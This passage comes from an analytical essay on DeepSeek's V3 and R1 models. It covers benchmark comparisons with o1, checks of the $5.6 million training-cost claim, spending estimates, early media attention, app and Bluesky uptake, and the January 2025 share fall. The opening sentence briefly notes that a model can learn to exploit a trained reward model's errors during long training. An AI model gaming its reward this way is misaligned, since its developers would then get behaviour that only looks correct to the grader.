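DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these tasks because a model can learn to exploit their errors during long training, although it had used one for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. R1-Zero's success is compatible with Shao and colleagues' suspicion that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, and the R1 paper also says that pretrained models have substantial potential for reasoning. But it was hard to tell from the earlier five-point improvement on MATH how large that potential was.

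R1-Zero had some exposure to worked examples through V3's pretraining text, which included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included these answers deliberately.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1 more useful, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples that human annotators had helped prepare. It then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model further on selected answers and general writing tasks, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat answers, it scored 87.6%, compared with 24.7% for R1-Zero.

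#### R1's scores and o1's

The R1 paper reports scores for both R1 and the December 2024 version of o1 on ten tests:

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2% | 90.2% |
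| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 each lead on five tests, but R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 8 on Aider and 17 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek's description of R1 as on par with o1 was accurate for mathematics and contest programming but too generous for science and factual knowledge.

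DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the testing conditions may have differed. R1's training data may also have included some of the test questions, since V3's pretraining text ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed text that shared a sequence of ten words or word pieces with a test question, but admitted that this would miss paraphrases.

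A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the pretraining data's cutoff date is a better check. R1 solved 78.8% of its problems and o1-mini solved 67.6%, but there was no score for the full o1. R1 also did well in the LMSYS ranking, which is based on users' votes. On 24 January 2025, three days before technology shares fell, it was tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model, after an adjustment for the style of the answers.

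#### Open weights and visible reasoning

Unlike o1, R1 had open weights. Users could also read its full chain of thought, while OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's. The November preview had already shown its reasoning, but DeepSeek had not released its weights or a paper explaining the method. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, made by distilling R1 into versions of Qwen and Llama.

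*Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity partly to R1's success, although Shao and colleagues had published the method 11 months before R1 came out.

### What was old and what was new

The main parts of V3's architecture were at least eight months old by 27 January 2025. The table also lists results and hardware that readers could have used to judge DeepSeek's progress.

| Component | First publication | Months before 27 January 2025 |
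|---|---|---|
| Small experts combined with shared ones | Dai and colleagues, January 2024 | 12 |
| GRPO | Shao and colleagues, February 2024 | 11 |
| MLA | DeepSeek-V2 paper, May 2024 | 8 |
| Scores near GPT-4o's in mathematics and short coding tasks | Zhu and colleagues, June 2024 | 7 |
| Technical details of the A100 cluster | An and colleagues, August 2024 | 5 |
| Scores near o1-preview's in mathematics | DeepSeek's announcement of R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | 2 |
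| Load balancing with an adjustable bias | Wang and others, 2024, before the V3 report | At least 1 |
| Multi-token prediction | Gloeckle and others, 2024, before the V3 report | At least 1 |
| 8-bit training of an extremely large model | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 | 1 |
| DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 | 1 |
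| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning without worked examples | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Less than 1 (seven days) |
| Open weights for a model near o1's level in mathematics | *DeepSeek-R1*, January 2025 | Less than 1 (seven days) |

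## What the $5.6 million training figure measured

DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3 is the assumed rental cost of three stages of training:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it didn't pay rent of $2 per GPU-hour, but that was a reasonable price. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which would put V3's training cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

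DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Ablation experiments remove one part of a design to see how much it helps. The total also excludes salaries, chip purchases, and the development of the R1-series model that generated reasoning examples for V3. It probably doesn't omit the cost of a failed attempt at the final run, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model.

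### Checking the figure against the hardware

Anyone can check the GPU-hours roughly with a common rule of thumb, which is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition needed to run the token through the model, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters. For V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

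Over the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, or about 9.6 billion seconds, each chip would have averaged 343 trillion operations per second. The H800's peak speed is 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most multiplications. V3's chips therefore ran at about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining. If DeepSeek had reported a third as many GPU-hours, its chips would have had to exceed their 16-bit peak.

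DeepSeek later reported a measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second for each chip in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The rule of thumb gives a lower speed because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens in the attention step. The paper puts the full requirement at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule, which raises the calculated speed to 386 trillion. It also reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the original figure. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so they show that its account is consistent but do not confirm it independently.

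*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, November 2025) provided an outside check on DeepSeek's figures. Press applied general formulas for the cost of training language models to V3's dimensions and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. He called the agreement with DeepSeek's figures "remarkably good". He concluded that V3 fitted the usual relationship between a model's size and its training cost, and that DeepSeek had found an especially favourable design within it.

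The agreement was partly luck, because two errors in Press's estimate pushed it in opposite directions. He assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek pretrained V3 on passages of about 4,000, which need much less work in the attention step. He also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chipmakers count them as two. With both errors corrected, his formula gives 3.7 × 10^24 operations, the same as Zhao and colleagues' 250 billion per token. At the chip speed he assumed, that would take about 3.4 million GPU-hours, roughly a quarter more than DeepSeek reported for pretraining. This is still good support for DeepSeek's figure, because a reasonable guess about chip speed can easily be off by that much.

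Press estimated the cost at only $2.9 million because he priced a GPU at $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, which mostly covers buying it. He thought full operating costs might add 50% to 100%, which would raise the price to $1.71 to $2.28 an hour, close to the $2 DeepSeek used.

Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can check V3's size, because DeepSeek released the weights, but not how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek secretly used twice as many tokens as it reported, the final run cost about $11 million. A $60 million run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A large hidden cost in the final run is therefore unlikely, whatever DeepSeek spent before it.

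### The same calculation for V2

Readers could have done a similar calculation in May 2024. In the V2 paper, DeepSeek gave the training time per trillion tokens, which was about 173,000 GPU-hours on H800s according to Ceramic AI, a company that has compared DeepSeek's training costs with those of other models. V2's pretraining therefore cost

173,000 GPU-hours × 8.1 × $2 ≈ $2.8 million

The reader had to supply the rental price, but the result doesn't depend much on it. At $4 an hour, V2 would have cost $5.6 million, which happens to be DeepSeek's figure for V3. Anyone with the V2 paper could therefore have calculated, more than eight months before technology shares fell, that a final run cost a few million dollars.

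V2 had roughly matched the original GPT-4, so its low cost was already significant. V2's figures would also have given a fair forecast of V3's cost. V3 has 76% more active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 83% more tokens, so it needed about 3.2 times as many operations. At V2's rate of operations per GPU-hour, pretraining would have taken 4.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $9 million. DeepSeek did it for $5.3 million because 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling let each chip do more work per hour. Although V3 is much larger than V2, it needed only 4% more GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 180,000.

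In May 2024 nobody outside DeepSeek knew how large V3 would be, so forecasting its training cost required guessing its size. But a reader who guessed twice the actual size would still have predicted a cost below $20 million.

### Why Llama cost eleven times as much

At the same $2 an hour, the GPU-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama were trained on about the same amount of text, and Willison put Llama's at 15 trillion tokens.

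Almost the whole difference in cost between Llama and V3 comes from the number of active parameters. Every token passes through all 405 billion of Llama's parameters but only 37 billion of V3's, a ratio of almost exactly eleven. The chips ran at similar speeds. By the rule of thumb, Llama needed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and Meta's H100s each performed about 328 trillion per second, only slightly fewer than DeepSeek's H800s. V3's 8-bit arithmetic should have made DeepSeek's chips much faster than Meta's, but the slow links and the extra communication between experts probably cancelled most of that gain.

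Llama is also an extreme comparison, because Meta chose a very large dense model. Zhao and colleagues calculated that Alibaba's dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model needs 394 billion operations per token. V3 needs 37% fewer than Qwen and about 90% fewer than Llama. Compared with Qwen, V3's efficiency would have looked impressive but hardly shocking. Sanderson and colleagues used the elevenfold difference from Llama as a rough measure of V3's efficiency, but cautioned that the two labs had used different GPUs and that V3 included other improvements.

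The comparison with Anthropic is harder because Anthropic has not published its GPU-hours. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and denied rumours that Anthropic had used a larger, more expensive model to train it. He didn't say whether this was a final-run cost at rental prices, as DeepSeek's was. If it was, Sonnet cost perhaps four to nine times as much to train as V3.

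### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei published his essay shortly after technology shares fell, mainly to defend export controls. He accepted DeepSeek's cost figure but argued that it was normal, since the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling for years. His argument has four steps:

1. Better methods and hardware cut the cost of a given level of ability by about four times a year.
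2. American labs had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o about a year earlier, so an equally good model should now cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount equal to about a twofold difference in training cost.
4. A model like V3 should therefore cost about eight times less than they did.

Since Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He praised DeepSeek's engineering, especially its smaller memory cache and its use of many expert subnetworks. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

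The yearly rate in the first step is partly a guess. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. He thought progress had since sped up, and put the current rate at "maybe ~4x" with other improvements included. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also gave four times a year as the usual estimate for algorithms. Amodei supported his figure with prices: Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, scored higher on almost every benchmark and cost about a tenth as much to use. But prices also depend on profit margins and the cost of running a model, so they are weaker evidence about training.

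The second step uses too long an interval. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before the essay and V3 in November and December, and he described the American models as 7 to 10 months older than V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in 7 to 10 months. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he compared V3 with models from half a year to a year earlier, and costs would fall by a factor of two in half a year.

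Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but his conclusion can be tested with a range of values. V3's actual cost was $5.6 million.

| Months between models | Allowance for V3's lower quality | Expected saving | Expected V3 cost if Sonnet cost $20 million | If $30 million | If $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2× | 8.0× | $2.5 million | $3.8 million | $6.3 million |
| 10 | 2× | 6.3× | $3.1 million | $4.7 million | $7.9 million |
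| 7 | 2× | 4.5× | $4.5 million | $6.7 million | $11.1 million |
| 10 | None | 3.2× | $6.3 million | $9.4 million | $15.7 million |
| 7 | None | 2.2× | $8.9 million | $13.4 million | $22.3 million |

If V3 really was worse by a factor of two, its cost was close to the trend and could have been either above or below it. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, its cost was below the trend in every case, by a factor of up to four. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, for which Amodei gave the least evidence.

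Amodei wrote that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding and remained ahead in many internal and external tests, and he considered a factor of two generous to DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the internal tests. The published scores are mixed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 beat the October 2024 version of Sonnet on 14 of 20 tests, including all three in mathematics and all three in Chinese. Several of these leads were under one point, and DeepSeek had chosen the tests. Sonnet led on graduate-level science and on SWE-bench Verified, and the latter result supports Amodei's claim about coding.

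V3's lead in mathematics also came partly from the R1-series model, whose development cost DeepSeek left out of the $5.576 million. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for a policy that would restrict DeepSeek. His claim that V3 did not fundamentally change the economics of AI is sound, but his claim that it was "probably not even" on trend is stronger than his numbers justify.

Even if he was right about the trend, many people had been wrong about the cost. If costs fall fourfold each year, a model that costs $40 million one year costs $10 million the next and $2.5 million the year after. Anyone who knew this in early 2024 should have expected that several labs could afford to train a model like Sonnet within a year or two. People who thought Chinese labs could not had to believe either that costs were falling much more slowly or that Chinese engineers could not keep up.

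### The cost of R1

DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training cost in January 2025. Epoch AI noticed that people discussing R1 often confused pretraining with the reinforcement learning that followed, and V3's $5.576 million training cost was easily mistaken for R1's.

Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate. They argued that reinforcement learning and creating training examples took a lot of computing power, and that disclosing the amount would show that DeepSeek had more GPUs than people believed. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that R1 was "probably very cheap" once DeepSeek had V3, because reasoning models were so new that a little training brought large gains.

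The company released its first estimate in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, as CTV News reported. DeepSeek again assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, the experimental model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, using 512 H800 GPUs. Training both cost about 5% as much as training V3, and adding V3's cost brings the sum to $5.87 million. That sum excludes preparatory experiments on A100 GPUs with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

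The times are plausible, though they required a demanding pace. R1-Zero trained for 650 rounds, writing 8,192 answers in each, or 16 per chip. A round therefore took about 18 minutes on average, including the updates to the model. For most of the training, answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, and writing one of that length in 18 minutes requires a speed of about 30 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues calculated a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second for V3's design on a typical network.

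If DeepSeek's figures are right, Amodei guessed correctly and Patel and colleagues were wrong about the final training. Patel and colleagues could still be right about the earlier research, whose cost DeepSeek did not disclose.

Some headlines repeated the earlier mistake on a smaller scale. A subheading in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of the whole model as $300,000, although the article explained that this came on top of about $6 million for V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also pointed out that the figure excluded V3, and reported outside estimates of V3's cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The highest estimates can only be right if they include research, staff and hardware.

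### What the company spent

High-Flyer's second cluster alone cost more than 17 times as much as V3's final run. Buying the 2,048 H800s used for V3 would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each, the H100 price quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. The $5.6 million figure is much lower because it covers renting the chips for only about eight weeks.

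Interconnects, a newsletter by a researcher at the American institute Ai2, estimated that DeepSeek's pretraining experiments had used two to four times the computing power reported for V3, or $11 million to $22 million at the same price. Labs usually test ideas in thousands of small runs before a large one. The researcher's own team had trained about 1,000 models to settle the post-training of a single release, Tülu 3. Including chips, electricity and salaries for a team that listed 139 technical authors, Interconnects put a year of DeepSeek's operations at closer to $500 million. The researcher acknowledged knowing little about business costs in China, so this is a rough guess.

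Epoch AI found that final training runs also account for a minority of what other AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Its analysis included OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave the largest estimates, putting DeepSeek's total server spending at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million. They believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which were spread over several sites and used for trading and serving customers as well as for research. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s. The rest were apparently H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, and some of these may only have been on order.

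Patel and colleagues were "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, but used the weaker word "believe" for their chip counts. They referred readers to their firm's model of the chip market for details. Apart from the H800s used for V3, the count of 50,000 chips rests on outside estimates.

People also changed the number as they repeated it. Amodei said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, then corrected himself in his essay. Interconnects described Patel's estimate as 50,000 "A100 equivalent" GPUs, which would be far less computing power, since an H100 or H800 is two to three times as powerful as an A100. Interconnects gave 20,000 as the low end of the range. The mix of chips also matters because H20s are good for running models but much less useful for training them.

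The H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate, because the United States had banned their sale to China from the start. Amodei wrote that if DeepSeek had any, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls, and later confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used for R1 before the ban on them took effect, according to The Decoder. That confirmation covers only 512 chips and doesn't settle whether DeepSeek also had H100s.

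Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs, which he thought had two to three times as many chips. DeepSeek looks much smaller in Interconnects, which compared DeepSeek's $500 million a year with American technology companies that were spending close to $10 billion a year on AI. The results differ partly because the two sources chose different American companies and partly because Amodei valued a stock of chips while Interconnects used a yearly budget. By either estimate, a lab near the frontier needed hundreds of millions of dollars, even though it could train one model for less than $6 million.

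## Who noticed DeepSeek, and when

Readers of the V2 paper could work out in May 2024 that DeepSeek trained its models cheaply, and some did so at once. On 7 May, the day Schmidt told Bloomberg that China was two or three years behind, the SemiAnalysis newsletter published *OpenAI Is Doomed* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). Patel and Nishball wrote that DeepSeek had trained V2 with a twentieth of GPT-4's computing power and come fairly close to it in performance. They concluded that Chinese companies were "now competitive as well".

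Patel and Nishball also checked whether DeepSeek was selling V2 at a loss. DeepSeek claimed that a machine with eight H800s could generate more than 50,000 tokens per second, or 180 million an hour. At DeepSeek's prices those tokens would bring in $50.40, while the machine cost about $15 an hour in China. They noted that no machine is busy all the time, but thought DeepSeek still had plenty of room to make money.

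Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. In issue 372 (Clark, 2024), dated 13 May, he called V2 "a really good model" and explained its attention method and its small experts. He predicted that Chinese AI models would become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones. He noted that China had many teams capable of real invention despite the export controls.

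This praise grew stronger as Chinese journalists repeated it. The interviewers who met Liang in July reported that a SemiAnalysis analyst thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Patel and Nishball had only called it probably the best "in terms of information and details shared", which is praise for DeepSeek's openness. Clark had joked that DeepSeek must have hired some of the "inscrutable wizards" who understand CUDA, Nvidia's notoriously difficult programming software. The interview, which ChinaTalk translated, turned this into a claim about unfathomable geniuses, and Liang had to explain that his staff were mostly recent graduates. The same article contains better evidence that specialists took the paper seriously. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, had used V2's training setup for his own models.

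Early praise is also easy to find once a company is famous. In the same post, Patel and Nishball described a Microsoft team's method for generating training data as "even more amazing" than Microsoft's latest small model, and few people now cite that praise as foresight. They said they were playing devil's advocate, and they did not believe OpenAI was doomed. Clark compared V2 with Llama 3, Mixtral and other open models, not with GPT-4. None of them predicted that DeepSeek would come close to OpenAI's best model within a year.

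### The price war and the business press

Business reporters covered V2's effect on prices without always mentioning DeepSeek. Liang's interviewers said that Zhipu cut a price five days after V2 came out. ByteDance followed on 15 May, charging 0.8 yuan per million tokens, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and four hours later Baidu made two of its models free.

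Two weeks after DeepSeek released V2, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Comes Out Fighting in China AI Price War With Drastic Discounts* (2024) presented the Alibaba and Baidu cuts as the possible start of a price war. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024), published in Fortune on 22 May, began with ByteDance and never named DeepSeek. It reported ByteDance's claim to be charging 99% less than the industry average, but ByteDance's price was only a fifth below the one yuan that DeepSeek was already charging. An American executive could have followed the price war closely without hearing of DeepSeek, which had set it off.

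In June, a Financial Times profile of High-Flyer described DeepSeek-V2 as cheaper than its rivals and among China's top models. A news aggregator lists the profile as *How Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer Capital Management developed its DeepSeek-V2 open-source LLM*, and Kris Yotam's wiki page *High Flyer* dates it to 9 June. Western investors who read the newspaper therefore had reason to know DeepSeek's name seven months before they sold their shares.

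Even Blaze News, a conservative American news site, reported that summer on DeepSeek's claim that its programming model was the first open one to beat GPT-4 Turbo. The people it interviewed found reasons not to worry. The economist Samuel Hammond said that American companies had comparable or better models, some of them unreleased. He was right about the unreleased models, since Meta had not yet published Llama 3.1 405B. A software engineer doubted that China's Communist Party would have let researchers give the model away if it were valuable. This argument was weaker, because Liang had commercial and cultural reasons for openness that did not depend on the model's quality.

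In work written for officials, ITIF included V2 in its comparison of test scores, but Triolo and Schaefer left DeepSeek off their list of central startups, and the commission left it out of its discussion of AI. Engineers who judged labs by their papers noticed DeepSeek sooner than analysts who surveyed the industry by company size, funding or products.

### From the R1 preview to V3

DeepSeek drew more attention in November, when it released a preview of R1. In *Reasoning Revealed*, the AI newsletter The Batch called DeepSeek an "up-and-coming" lab and said its model performed about as well as o1-preview on several tests. Anyone could try the preview on the web, with a limit of 50 messages a day.

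ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" that month and claimed that its model had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests. That overstated the result, since both models were previews and DeepSeek itself had reported that they were roughly equal in mathematics. But unlike Clark in May, ChinaTalk compared DeepSeek with the leading American models. It published another article, *Deepseek: From Hedge Fund to Frontier Model Maker*, on 9 December. Schmidt changed his mind about China in the same weeks, but the models he named came from Alibaba and Tencent.

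Programmers tested V3 after its weights appeared on 25 December, before DeepSeek had announced the model. Willison thought it looked very significant and reported that it ranked second, behind o1, in a comparison of models' ability to edit code. The next day Karpathy wrote on X that DeepSeek had trained a "frontier-grade" model on "a joke of a budget". Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost* quotes the post.

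The technology press covered V3 quickly but mostly compared it with other open models. TechCrunch's *DeepSeek's new AI model appears to be one of the best open challengers yet* (2024) came out on 26 December, the same day as SiliconANGLE's report, which opened with V3's results against two other open models. A day later, TechNode's *DeepSeek launches new AI model with 671 billion parameters rivaling GPT-4o* (2024) described V3 as equal to the best closed models. On 28 December, Gong (2024) of Chinese state television's English service described V3 as a cost-effective challenge to the AI giants in *DeepSeek-V3 model*.

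TechCrunch followed up the same week with *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024), in which its reporters confirmed that V3 sometimes identified itself as OpenAI's chatbot. Readers who already believed that Chinese labs copied American ones could easily have taken this as proof. The Batch focused more on the economics, and suggested in *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* that V3 might change "the equation for training costs".

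### Website visits and app downloads

Public interest did rise after V3, though from a very low level. The figures below are estimates of daily worldwide visits to DeepSeek's website by Similarweb, a web analytics company. The figure for 24 January comes directly from Similarweb, and the others come from TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*.

| Date | Daily visits |
|---|---|
| 9 November 2024 | 88,200 |
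| 25 December 2024 | 336,800 |
| 29 December 2024 | 1 million |
| 24 January 2025 | 6.2 million |
| 25 January 2025 | 8.2 million |

In early November, ChatGPT had more than a thousand times as many visits as DeepSeek. Visits to DeepSeek then tripled in the four days after V3's weights appeared, so people had noticed V3. By 25 January, before American technology shares fell, DeepSeek had the third most visited AI website in the ranking. These figures are global and do not show how many visitors were American.

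DeepSeek's phone app came out on 10 January, ten days before R1. DeepSeek (2025) announced it on 15 January as a free app powered by V3, with a "Deep-Think mode". The app-tracking company Appfigures gave the first useful count of American users in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025), which reported that about 99,000 people in the United States had downloaded the app on iPhones by Thursday 23 January. The United States accounted for 15% of the app's iPhone downloads, and China for 35%. On Google's app store, Algeria and Egypt were ahead of the United States.

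Total downloads across the two stores rose from about 1 million on Friday 24 January to 2.6 million on Monday morning. Tech Edition's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT as the No. 1 app on the App Store* adds that more than 80% of these downloads came in the final week. The app therefore had at most about 520,000 downloads in its first ten days, or roughly 50,000 a day, compared with about 500,000 a day over the last weekend.

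DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's American store on Sunday 26 January, the day before shares fell. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) reported this on Monday. That day President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* reports that by then the app was also first among free iPhone apps in 51 other countries.

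App counts are rough. Similarweb estimated that DeepSeek's app had 1.64 million daily users on Android phones on 24 January, about four times Appfigures' total for downloads from Google's store. Part of the difference may come from China, where Google's store does not operate and DeepSeek used other Android stores.

### How the news spread on Bluesky

Social media posts can show who was talking about DeepSeek, which downloads cannot. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) studied 17 groups of 277 to 3,535 users on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They found the groups through starter packs, which are lists of recommended accounts that users share. Six groups were connected to AI, such as researchers or activists for and against it, and eleven belonged to academic fields. They collected every post from 1 January to 1 March 2025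 that contained "deepseek" or "deep seek".

To separate the effect of friends from the effect of outside news, they adapted a model of how diseases spread. In this model, someone who has not yet posted about DeepSeek starts to do so at the rate

βe + μ

Here e is the number of accounts the person follows that are actively discussing DeepSeek, β is the influence of each one, and μ is the influence of everything else, including the news. Huynh and colleagues gave μ one value for 27 January and another for all other days. They then calculated

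R₀ = (β/γ) × λ

where γ is the rate at which people stop discussing the subject and λ measures how strongly the group's connections can amplify a discussion. If R₀ is above 1, a discussion can grow through the network alone. Below 1, it dies out unless outside news keeps it going.

| Group | Users who posted about DeepSeek | Outside influence on 27 January compared with normal | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
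| General AI topics | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Engineering | 7.3% | 116 times | 1.27 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Political science | 4.0% | 110 times | 1.28 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

Only four groups showed a small rise soon after R1 came out on 20 January: general AI topics, AI research, computer science and engineering. The groups further from AI stayed mostly quiet until 27 January. AI researchers also had the smallest jump in outside influence of any group with reliable estimates. They probably already discussed DeepSeek on ordinary days, whereas economists rarely did until it was in the news. This is only suggestive, because Huynh and colleagues sometimes had to measure the normal level after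 the event instead of before.

Huynh and colleagues chose Monday 27 January because of the app ranking, the fall in shares and the press coverage, so their study does not independently establish that attention peaked that day. Activity peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of that Monday in all but one of the groups with reliable estimates. Because the study counted a person as active for 24 hours after each post, the busiest 24 hours in those groups must have begun on Monday morning or early afternoon. Supporters of AI kept the discussion going longest, and their activity peaked 2.9 days after the start of Monday.

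Bluesky's users are not typical of the public, and many people read about a subject without posting. The data also begin a week after DeepSeek released V3's weights, so they miss the first reactions. But they show that the first weeks of January were relatively quiet, so V3 had not started a lasting discussion.

### Why R1 reached people whom V3 had not

DeepSeek published its main papers in English on a public archive, and Patel and Nishball were discussing the V2 paper a day after the model came out, so language cannot explain why so many people overlooked the company. Language did make it harder to learn about the company itself. Liang gave few interviews, and an English translation of his July interview appeared in ChinaTalk only after four months.

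Free access is not a sufficient explanation either, because people could use a free reasoning model on DeepSeek's website from November and a free phone app from 10 January. R1 removed the main reasons to wait. DeepSeek released it with the claim that it equalled the full o1, which OpenAI sold to subscribers. Futurism repeated the claim the next day, warning that nobody had independently verified it. Ordinary users could also understand what DeepSeek was offering without knowing what a GPU-hour was. On 28 January, Brown (2025) told British readers of GB News that they could have unlimited use of a kind of model for which ChatGPT charged up to $200 a month.

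Open weights helped outsiders check R1, and Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek's AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.* gave this as a reason for scientists' interest. But V2 and V3 had open weights too, so openness matters here mainly because R1 was the first open model with a strong claim to match o1. In *Import AI 397*, Clark wrote that R1 challenged the idea of a significant Western lead, a claim he had not made about V2. He thought people were missing the most important result, that developers could turn other models into reasoning models with 800,000 examples from R1.

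In December, Google had released its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which was cheaper than R1 and beat it on the three benchmarks Google reported. Patel and colleagues thought it stood up well to R1 but received "none of the hype", and suggested that Google's poor marketing and R1's Chinese origin might explain the difference. Unlike DeepSeek, Google had not released the model's weights or published a training cost of a few million dollars, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nationality. Still, the lack of hype for Google's model makes it unlikely that the public reacted to R1 only because it was cheap and capable.

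Patel and colleagues also wrote on 31 January that they had been discussing DeepSeek for months while the American public "has not cared". Their post from May supports this. The journalist Karen Hao complained more broadly in Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* that technical critics had long argued for cheaper methods and "weren't being listened to". She meant critics of OpenAI's spending in general, most of whom had made no prediction about DeepSeek.

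## What share prices showed

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by 17%, from $142.62 to about $118. The company lost $589 billion of market value, according to Bloomberg data in The Edge Singapore. That was more than twice the previous one-day record, the $279 billion Nvidia lost in September 2024. Reuters put the January loss at $593 billion (*DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, republished in The Kathmandu Post, 2025). Investors had been able to read the V3 report for a month and try R1 for a week, so the timing of the fall is evidence about what surprised them.

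### The sell-off and the rebound

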